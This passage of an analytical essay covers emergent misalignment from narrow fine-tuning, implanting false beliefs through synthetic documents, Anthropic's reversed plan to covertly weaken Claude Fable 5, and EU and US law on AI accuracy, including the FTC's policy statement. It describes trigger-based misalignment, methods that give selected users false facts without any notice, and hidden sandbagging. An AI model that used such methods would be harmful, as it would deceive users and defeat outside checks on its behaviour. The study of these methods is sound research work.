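Later work supports this account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in models that had behaved well. They searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified the relevant directions before any bad training and compared them with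 random ones, which is better evidence of a cause than finding the directions afterwards.

The effect has also appeared in other models. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Turner and colleagues in which models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models on insecure code, and matched copies on secure code. Alignment scores fell in all four models after training on insecure code.

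The size of the effect varies greatly between questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could partly predict which questions would get bad answers after fine-tuning from the model's activations beforehand. They also tried different learning schedules, but none clearly reduced the broad damage while letting the model learn the narrow task equally well.

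### Wrong about one subject only

A developer who wanted false answers about one subject would train the model to stay correct about everything else. Dubiński and colleagues did much the same with recipes, fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture in which every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient and every other recipe was normal. They then asked the models general questions, each in an ordinary version and a version about the sea.

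Trained with 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions and was as accurate as the original model on a truthfulness test. But it had learned to behave badly around fish in general, not just to write bad recipes. When the user asked how to make a quick buck "in the maritime industry", 4.3% of its answers were misaligned, and when the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% were.

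The cue that triggers bad behaviour can be harder to guess than the fish cue. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned the same two models on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, misalignment on the standard questions stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. But when the same questions came with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembled the training data, the rates reached 22.3% and 31.2% with only 20% insecure code.

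This also makes repairs look less reliable. Wang and colleagues reduced misalignment to 0.1% by fine-tuning a misaligned model on 120 examples of secure code, and correct health advice worked nearly as well. But they tested the repaired models with ordinary questions. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned misaligned models on up to 10,000 helpful conversations and could still bring back the bad behaviour with code-related cues.

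The apparent reason for wrong answers in the training data affects whether a model becomes broadly misaligned. In the original 2025 work, models did not become broadly misaligned when the users in the training data asked for insecure code for educational purposes. Developers use a similar method called inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction that permits the bad behaviour to the training data. Dubiński and colleagues found that both approaches removed the misalignment on standard tests but not on prompts that resembled the training data. After inoculation, even an instruction with the opposite meaning could trigger misalignment. The remaining effect was smaller when the training answers came from the model itself or included its reasoning.

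None of these experiments trained a model to mislead only people who seemed to be planning an attack. A model trained that way might learn a narrower, more defensible rule than "harm the user". The results on educational requests make this plausible, but they also suggest that a developer who tested the model only with ordinary questions could miss the damage.

### Implanting false beliefs

Another approach is to change what the model treats as true, so that it gives false answers the same way it gives correct ones. Synthetic document fine-tuning does this by training a model on invented articles, textbook passages and news reports that all assume a false claim.

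*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested how deep such beliefs go. The researchers implanted 24 false facts, normally one at a time, in the open model Llama 3.3 70B, using 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages for each fact. The facts ranged from plausible recent events to obvious falsehoods, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square.

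The researchers counted a belief as deep if it affected related tasks, persisted when challenged, and resembled real knowledge in the model's activations. One model learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked such models to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They challenged the belief by telling the models that their training had included something false, and by having a second model argue against the belief over four turns.

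Most of the implanted beliefs passed these tests. Putting the false fact in the prompt also affected related tasks, but the model often abandoned the fact when challenged. Editing the parameters directly did badly on all the tests. Longer reasoning barely weakened the implanted beliefs in another model, Qwen3 32B.

Obvious falsehoods held up less well. The model with the wrong law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. In a smaller model, classifiers trained on the activations could also tell most implanted falsehoods from true statements. They failed on all the invented events dated after the model's original training data ended and on three of the five dated before. A difference in the activations could help someone find out which facts a developer had changed, but it doesn't prove disbelief, since the synthetic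 documents may differ from ordinary text in other ways.

A false belief is deep when it influences a model's answers to related questions, so a convincing falsehood about a dangerous chemical, taught for safety, could also corrupt advice on storing the chemical or treating someone exposed to it. Most people who ask such questions have good reasons. If one in 1,000 is an attacker, false answers mislead 999 honest users for each attacker. Training on false documents has also shown little advantage so far over leaving material out, as O'Brien and colleagues found with dangerous biology.

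Normally, each new set of false facts requires another round of fine-tuning. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) instead trained one model, Qwen3 8B, to accept any fact placed in a special part of its prompt. On simple questions about facts not seen in training, the original model 9% of the time acted on the false fact without mentioning the prompt. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The trained model's beliefs held up less well under challenge than those from separate fine-tuning, but it stayed better at telling real things from fictional ones.

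Sutradhar and Roger developed the method for safety tests, where researchers may want a model to believe that it is not in a test. In principle, a developer could also use it to give selected users false facts and everyone else true ones. The selected users would see no refusal or notice, and the developer could change the facts without retraining the model.

### Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic announced a limit that would have been invisible to the users it affected. Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, has the same parameters as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners, but adds safeguards for general use. If a classifier detects a request about dangerous biology or cyber attacks, for example, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is notified of the switch.

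Anthropic originally planned to treat frontier language-model development differently. This category includes building the systems that train the largest models and designing chips for them. Anthropic's system card said that the safeguards would "not be visible to the user" and that Anthropic would limit how effective Fable's answers were instead of having it switch to another model. Anthropic has since replaced the passage, but Willison (2026), a blogger who writes about AI, quoted it at the time.

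The passage listed three methods. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives. Steering vectors shift the model's activations in a chosen direction, as Wang and colleagues did with persona features. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of parameters that a developer can apply only when needed. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

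Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models still gives reasons for a limit. The company worries about speeding up AI development in general, and especially about helping other developers build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards. It says it is unsure how severe these risks are. Its terms of service already ban using Claude to develop competing models, but a classifier also affects people who ignore the terms.

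The card also reports that early prototypes of the hidden limit caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5, along with what Anthropic calls "apparent distress". Anthropic says the version it launched did not increase apparent distress compared with the model without the safeguard.

Researchers objected within hours, and Goldman (2026) collected several of their arguments in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to the best models "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the policy strengthened the claim that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic had the policy backwards, because if the leading company wanted to slow progress, it should stop using its own best model for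 frontier research and let others use it. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, feared that the limits would hold back AI work on diseases such as cancer.

Other critics feared that the secrecy would keep academics from measuring Fable's abilities or using it for research in the public interest, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

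Anthropic reversed the policy on June 10, the day after the release. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson told Goldman. Anthropic would now visibly switch requests about frontier development to Opus 4.8. The revised system card, dated June 11, says that Anthropic's apps show the user which model answered. Programmers who connect to the model directly get a refusal with a stated reason by default, but can choose to have a weaker model answer instead.

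### The case for secrecy and its costs

In a statement quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic said it hid the limit because people can probe a visible safeguard, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can target fewer requests. Anthropic warned that the visible version would flag more harmless requests while it improved the classifiers. Thezvi accepts this reasoning to an extent, because evaders can learn from a visible switch exactly which wordings work.

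Visible safeguards can be clumsy. Understanding AI reported that on June 10 the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to another model, though presumably because of the biology safeguard. On Terminal-Bench, a set of programming tasks, 20.9% of Fable's attempts hit a safeguard and continued on Opus 4.8. Fable scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. If the switched attempts had matched Opus 4.8's average and the rest had matched Mythos 5's, Fable would have scored about 86.9%. Its lower actual score may be partly due to chance, or the safeguards may have triggered mostly on tasks where Mythos 5 had a larger advantage.

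A hidden limit avoids these visible interruptions, but it gives users a reason to doubt answers that the developer did not weaken. Suppose 5% of ordinary answers and all weakened answers are poor. If the developer weakens 0.03% of answers, a poor answer has only about a 0.6% chance of being a weakened one, which would hardly matter to an average user.

But by Anthropic's figures, the affected 0.03% of requests would have come from under 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average number of requests, the limit would affect at least 30% of what they sent. A poor answer at one of them would then have about a 90% chance of having been weakened by the limit. If they sent ten times the average, the limit would affect about 3% of their requests, and the chance would be about 38%. Researchers who don't know whether their organisation is on the list can't tell which figure applies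 to them. As thezvi argues, a visible switch that affects ten times as many requests could therefore do less harm than a hidden limit that makes far more people suspicious.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the developer's claims. Users can count visible switches and complain about mistakes, but nobody outside Anthropic could have confirmed the 0.03%. An independent tester who got a low score from Fable on machine-learning tasks would not have known whether the model lacked the ability or Anthropic had weakened it, so the score would have been useless as a measure of the underlying model's ability.

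Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* warns that other companies could use the methods behind the hidden limit to change answers for one political party or one person, and that governments could press them to do so. The limit would have made Claude act against its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how it wants the model to behave, without any change to that document or to the model's ordinary training. The constitution says that Claude should make its failures to help clear "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response". Forethought wants companies to promise not to make such hidden changes and to publish standards for the whole system, not only for the model.

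One reply is that hidden influence on answers is already common. As thezvi points out, every AI company trains its models to avoid some kinds of output without telling users each time, and even the developers don't always know what the training has suppressed. But testers can find those limits because they apply to everyone who asks the same question. A limit that depends on a secret judgement about the user or the request is much harder to find.

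Making the limit visible didn't resolve objections to the limit itself. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category. Howard's complaint about unequal access also applies to a visible limit.

For a model with many honest users, the evidence favours openly switching to a weaker model when its answer is safe to give, and refusing when it isn't. False answers put honest users at risk, and training a model to give them can make it behave badly elsewhere. Secretly weakening the model can avoid that damage, but a capable evader can detect the change with a modest number of tests, while ordinary users can't. A developer worried about evasion can instead ban accounts or offer the full model only to vetted users. It can also keep the classifier's details secret while letting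 an outside auditor count how often the classifier triggers and how often it is wrong.

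## Does the law require, allow or forbid deliberate inaccuracy?

Most laws about predictions push towards accuracy. A few forbid using information that would improve a prediction. The US federal government claims that some state rules against discrimination force AI models to give false answers.

### European duties to be accurate

Article 15 of the EU's 2024 AI Act will require high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers will also have to state the system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. The article doesn't require the highest possible accuracy, so a bank could probably still comply if its model gave up two percentage points of accuracy to treat groups more equally, as long as the model remained accurate enough for lending and the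 instructions gave the true figure.

The accuracy principle in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires the personal data an organisation holds to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The organisation must take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that are inaccurate for the purpose they are used for. Storing a deliberately false prediction about a named person as fact could break this rule. A weather app that stores a phone's position and labels it as approximate probably would not, because the position is accurate enough for that use.

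According to one of the GDPR's recitals, which guide how courts read the law, organisations that profile people should minimise the risk of errors and prevent discriminatory effects. Both aims appear in the same sentence, with no indication of which matters more if they conflict.

### Insurance prices that ignore sex

EU law bars insurers from charging men and women different prices, even where sex accurately predicts risk. A 2004 directive introduced the ban but let member states allow a difference where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The Belgian consumer group Test-Achats challenged this exemption, and in March 2011 the EU Court of Justice struck it down, with effect from 21 December 2012. The Court reasoned that the exemption had no end date and so could have kept the directive from ever achieving equal treatment. It reached this decision without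 finding that the statistics were wrong.

The ruling therefore removes an input that everyone agrees can improve predictions. This raises the irreducible error, although the ruling doesn't set a minimum error.

Suppose half of an insurer's young drivers are men, who cost an average of €1,000 a year in claims, and half are women, who cost €600. If the insurer knows nothing else about them, it must now charge everyone €800, which is €200 too low for the average man and €200 too high for the average woman. The mean squared error in expected cost rises from 0 to 40,000.

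The insurer might recover some of this accuracy from the driver's job. If half of the drivers work in construction, where 80% are men, and half in care, where 80% are women, the expected cost is €920 for a construction worker and €680 for a care worker. Charging those prices lowers the mean squared error to 25,600. Men then pay €872 on average and women €728, so more than a third of the original gap returns. A woman in construction pays €320 more than her expected cost, a larger error than under the flat price.

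The European Commission's guidelines on the ruling allow insurers to use a factor that is correlated with sex, such as engine size, if it is a risk factor in its own right. The job in the example would not qualify, because it matters only by revealing the driver's sex. In real data, the distinction is seldom so clear. Stephen McDonald, an economist at Newcastle University, examined British car insurance quotes from before and after the ban and found signs that insurers were using occupation as a proxy for sex among young drivers, the group in which risk differs most between the sexes.

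The contracts insurers choose to offer can also weaken the effect of a ban. Before the ruling, Finkelstein, Poterba and Rothschild (2009) modelled a ban on sex-based pricing for British annuities, which pay a retired person an income for life. They estimated that if insurers offered a menu of contracts, the ban could transfer only half as much money from men to women as it would if everyone had to buy the same contract. This simulation is weaker evidence than a comparison of real prices.

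### A US ban on adjusting test scores

In the 1980s, many public employment offices in the United States ranked applicants on a federal aptitude test within their own racial group. Two applicants with different raw scores could therefore have the same reported score. Section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991 ended the practice. It forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

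Test-Achats makes insurers ignore a real difference between the average man and the average woman, whereas section 106 makes employers leave differences in test scores as they are. But section 106 doesn't require a test to be accurate, and it can forbid an adjustment that would improve predictions. In the earlier example of university grades, comparing students with others of their own gender made the predictions more accurate. Section 106 would forbid that adjustment if the exam were a hiring test.

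### From federal purchasing to state law

In the current US dispute, the federal government presents itself as the defender of accuracy. Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025, barred federal agencies from buying AI models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas", according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's analysis, *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). In *Comments of TechFreedom* (2026), Szóka, Jung and Boulton of the think tank TechFreedom quote a proposed purchasing rule from June 2026. The rule would require contractors' language models to answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty, and would forbid contractors to deliberately build partisan judgements into the output. These conditions apply only to federal purchases, so a developer that doesn't want federal contracts can ignore them.

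Executive Order 14365, of December 11, 2025, targeted state AI laws. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) recounts that the Senate had voted 99 to 1 that July to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI regulation. The order tried to achieve something similar to the moratorium without Congress. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, 90 days to explain when federal law overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models".

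The order's main example was Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act of May 2024. The Act required measures against algorithmic discrimination, meaning automated decisions that unlawfully disadvantage a group. The order claimed that the Act could "force AI models to produce false results".

Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the Act in April 2026. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the Justice Department joined the case and argued that the Act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by compelling developers to discriminate. On April 27 a federal court ordered Colorado's attorney general not to enforce the Act while the case and the state's rulemaking continued.

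Colorado replaced the Act in May, before the case ended. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives consumers rights and information about automated decisions. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Moriarty writes that the revision made existing federal and state civil rights laws the standard for judging bias.

On July 1, 2026, almost four months after its deadline, the FTC released its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a proposal open to public comment until July 31. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) said that Colorado's law "appears to coerce companies into altering the output of their AI models".

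The FTC does not appear to have adopted the statement by early October. PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem*, written after the comment period, reports that the agency had not finalised it and had given no date. DiResta's *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation* also describes it as a proposal. Even a final version would not by itself create new legal duties, because a policy statement only explains how the agency intends to apply existing law.

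### The FTC's argument

Section 5 of the FTC Act already forbids deceptive business practices. A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision.

The FTC argues that by selling AI systems as tools for solving problems, companies tell consumers, openly or by implication, that the systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow. Its examples include xAI's description of its Grok model as a "truth-seeking AI companion". The FTC accepts that a system can have several aims, such as being brief, clear and accurate. But Mondaq's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* explains that the FTC assumes consumers expect accuracy unless the company tells them otherwise.

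In the FTC's sense, a company steers its system when it deliberately designs it to pursue an objective that users did not ask for and would not expect. The FTC's main example is a developer that secretly trains a model to distort answers to factual questions to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices". The FTC would consider steering likely to deceive whatever the company's motive, whether that is to comply with a state law, avoid public criticism or promote its employees' politics.

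The FTC's theory concerns what a system is designed to do, not how often it succeeds, so hallucinations (the false statements that language models make by mistake) are not steering. A model that gets 5% of answers wrong could be deceptive if its developer chose some of those errors, even though one that gets 30% wrong despite its developer's best efforts could be lawful. But Spencer Fane (2026), another law firm, notes that a company could still deceive consumers by overstating its system's accuracy.

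The deception arises when a developer designs a model to behave differently from what consumers expect, so a company can avoid it by telling them what to expect. The disclosure must be clear and prominent enough to change their expectations, which a sentence buried in the terms of service would not do. The FTC also doubts that a single notice is enough if later advertising contradicts it. With adequate disclosure, a company could apparently sell a deliberately inaccurate model.

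The FTC accepts that the FTC Act does not expressly override state law. But it argues that if a state requires a company to deceive consumers, the federal law prevails through implied preemption, because the company cannot obey both laws.

According to Mondaq's *The FTC's Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026), the proposal would not prohibit limits that prevent cyberattacks or block content that the First Amendment clearly does not protect. It is less clear whether the proposal would allow hidden limits with other purposes. For example, Anthropic first planned a limit for Claude Fable 5 that would have weakened answers about AI development without telling the user. Its aim was not ideological, but few users would have expected such a limit, and a mention in a long technical document might not count as adequate disclosure.

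### Does Colorado's law require false output?

Moriarty points out that the original Act did not tell companies to build ideological bias into their models. The FTC objects to the Act's likely effect. The Act imposed a broad duty to avoid output that might lead to a disparate impact, which means worse results for one group under a rule that is the same for everyone. The duty also covered the results of a customer's foreseeable use of the output. The FTC believes the replacement raises many of the same concerns, because a developer may still be liable for discriminatory outcomes its customers cause.

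A law could force a model to make errors if it required equal approval rates for groups whose true outcomes differ, as Zhao and Gordon's bound showed. US discrimination law generally doesn't require equal rates. Under federal employment discrimination law, an employer can defend a test that one group passes less often by showing that the test is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. The challenger can still win by pointing to an alternative that would serve the employer's purpose with less disparity. When several models are almost equally accurate, the employer can comply by choosing one with less disparity, without falsifying any predictions. If Colorado's new law follows these standards, as Moriarty's account suggests, the claim that it requires false output is weak.

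A company can also change a decision without changing the prediction behind it. Suppose a lender approves everyone with at least an 82% chance of repayment and finds that this excludes far more applicants from one group. If it lowers the threshold to 78% for everyone, each applicant's predicted chance stays the same. The lender may lose money on the extra loans, but it hasn't told anyone anything false.

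The FTC has a better argument about incentives. A developer that can't control its customers, and risks a penalty for each violation, might reduce differences between groups more than the law requires without disclosing it. The proposal offers little evidence on whether developers do this. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE* (2026) observes that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical, and that the real one is an ordinary case about a company that exaggerated what its product could do.

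### Does removing bias lower accuracy?

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026), writing with 20 other attorneys general, including Colorado's, denies that efforts to prevent discrimination make models less accurate. It argues that models were never neutral, because developers choose the training data and then adjust the model's behaviour. Each step, it says, can introduce bias that a responsible company has to correct.

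One of the office's examples is iTutorGroup, which paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle a federal claim that its software automatically rejected older job applicants. If the software's purpose was to find qualified people, it would have done so better without the age rule. Beaudet, writing for an industry group, makes a similar point about facial recognition, which developers have to fine-tune to work on both Black and white faces. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center objects that the FTC treats any attempt to address bias as making a system less accurate.

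These examples show that correcting bias doesn't always lower accuracy, though some fairness rules do lower it, depending on the data.

The attorneys general also overstate their case on safety. They list measures that stop models from helping people build weapons of mass destruction and conclude that none of these reduces accuracy. A refusal doesn't reduce accuracy, because it makes no prediction, but unlearning and data filtering are intended to make the model less accurate about the dangerous subject. Such measures may be justified, but only by the harm they prevent.

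### Who decides what is accurate?

Anyone who knows which borrowers defaulted can count the errors of a classifier that predicts loan defaults. People also ask chatbots whether a war was just or a president successful, and no list of correct answers exists for those questions. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), a critique by the law firm ZwillGen, argues that the FTC misunderstands how developers build AI systems and what "accurate" means.

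Szóka and colleagues compare the proposal with a 2004 petition that asked the FTC to investigate the Fox News slogan "Fair and Balanced". The agency's chairman declined because nobody could evaluate the slogan without evaluating the news. Szóka and colleagues argue that Anthropic's description of its Claude models as "safe, accurate, and secure" raises the same problem. Courts also treat vague boasts as puffery, which nobody can prove false. Szóka and colleagues count as puffery OpenAI's statement that it is working to make AI "more useful and reliable".

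They argue that a chatbot's answers are mostly the developer's speech, and that the Constitution bars the government from correcting a speaker's bias. In a 2024 case about social media feeds, the Supreme Court wrote that it is not the government's job to decide what "the right balance of private expression" is. Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to reply that it is targeting misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment does not protect, rather than editorial judgements.

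An earlier FTC case suggests how far that reply could succeed. The agency sued Agora Financial over a book that promised a way to treat diabetes. The court refused to judge the book's medical theories but allowed the FTC to act on two advertising claims that anyone could check. One was that the method did not involve diet, although part of it did. The other was that the method was scientifically proven to work in 28 days, although nobody had tested this.

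By the same logic, the FTC would have a strong case if a company advertised that it never adjusts its model's answers for political reasons and its own training instructions showed that it did. The court would need to decide only whether the company did what it denied doing, not whether the answers were true. Sayyed (2026) credits the FTC with restating several settled principles correctly and notes that AI products are not exempt from Section 5. The proposal is harder to defend when the FTC infers a promise of neutrality from general marketing and then asks whether an answer was ideological.

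The FTC's solution, disclosure, raises its own free speech problem. Szóka and colleagues argue that the government can't make a company tell customers that its product isn't designed to give the best answer, since the company may have designed it that way because it thinks the answers are better. The Supreme Court lets the government require disclosures that are factual and uncontroversial. That might cover a notice that a hiring tool adjusts its rankings to reduce differences between groups, but it would not cover a notice that the tool is ideologically biased.

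The comments did not divide neatly along political lines. The R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) shares the FTC's concern about a patchwork of state rules, and cites a count of more than 1,800 pending AI-related laws, most of them in the states. But it warns the agency against policing algorithmic speech. The Cato Institute agrees that state laws raise free speech issues, but urges the FTC to use its own powers with restraint.

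The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security research group, wants the FTC to do more. Its *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) calls the proposal an important step and asks the FTC to make companies tell users when an answer relies heavily on media controlled by hostile governments. This disclosure would describe the information's source, so the FTC would not have to decide whether the information was true.

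### Can the FTC override a state law?

The attorneys general argue that only Congress or the courts can decide that federal law displaces state law. States have had their own laws against unfair and discriminatory business practices for as long as the FTC Act has existed, and have applied them to each new technology. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, adds that obeying a consumer protection law does not deceive consumers.

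The FTC's claim that companies can't comply with both laws is also hard to reconcile with its acceptance that a clear disclosure can prevent deception. A company could adjust its model as Colorado requires, tell users it has done so, and comply with both. The conflict would be unavoidable only if the state forbade the disclosure or if no disclosure could prevent the deception. Arnold & Porter suggests that the FTC might instead rely on a looser test, under which federal law overrides a state law that obstructs its purpose. The agency would then argue that Colorado's law makes hidden steering more likely, even though it doesn't require it.

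No court has ruled on this theory. In March 2026, before the proposal appeared, TechFreedom (2026) noted that none of the FTC's consumer protection cases about AI seemed to have produced a decision on the merits. The agency's past policy statements on unfairness and deception had summarised settled law, but there was little settled law on AI to summarise. Moriarty thinks the FTC barely argues for preemption, and that the proposal's main effect is to put forward a fairly aggressive theory for regulating AI companies, although it is part of a campaign to regulate them less.

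For now, a developer that corrects a disparity between groups without saying so risks a federal claim of deception, while one that leaves the disparity alone may break state law. The NCLC (2026) warns that this will discourage companies from complying with laws against discrimination. Disclosing the correction would reduce the federal risk, but Arnold & Porter says it is unclear whether a general statement that the system follows anti-discrimination law would be enough.

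### How could anyone prove deliberate steering?

To win a case, the FTC would have to show what consumers believed. Its main evidence is the claim that more than 90% of the time, they accept AI output without checking it. Szóka and colleagues traced this figure to a magazine article about Anthropic's research, which found that 8.7% of users check facts and claims in their conversations with Claude. People may not check because they are busy or don't much care about the answer, so the figure doesn't show that they believe the system is neutral. It could also miss anyone who checks an answer elsewhere, such as in a search engine. A survey of what users expect would be better evidence.

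The FTC would then have to show that the company made the errors deliberately, and one wrong answer would be weak evidence of that. PYMNTS points out that AI systems give different answers to the same question, and that the agency has no test to separate an honest mistake from a deliberate one.

Many answers together can reveal a political slant. Suppose a tester asks a chatbot 400 factual questions on politically disputed subjects and the chatbot gets 40 wrong. If the errors had nothing to do with politics, about 20 would favour each side. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would happen by chance only about 0.2% of the time, so it would be strong evidence of a slant.

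But a slant can arise without anyone intending it. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies reports that American language models draw too heavily on state-aligned media in answers about international conflicts. It attributes this to how much those outlets publish and to their lack of paywalls. A model that learned a slant this way could produce the same 30 to 10 split as one trained to mislead.

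Evidence from inside the company could distinguish the two. Investigators could compare the model's answers before and after a particular stage of training, and read the instructions the company gave to the people or programs that scored those answers. The FTC can demand information from companies, and in 2025 it ordered seven chatbot companies to report on their safety practices, according to PPC Land. Without internal records, an outside tester could show that a model's errors lean one way but would struggle to show why.

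Even good records may not show whether an error was deliberate. The attorneys general expect that developers may eventually be able to prevent hallucinations, and that any that remain could then result from design decisions. If a company knows of an inexpensive way to correct some kind of error but decides not to use it because it would slow the model, the error comes partly from the limits of the technology and partly from the company's priorities.
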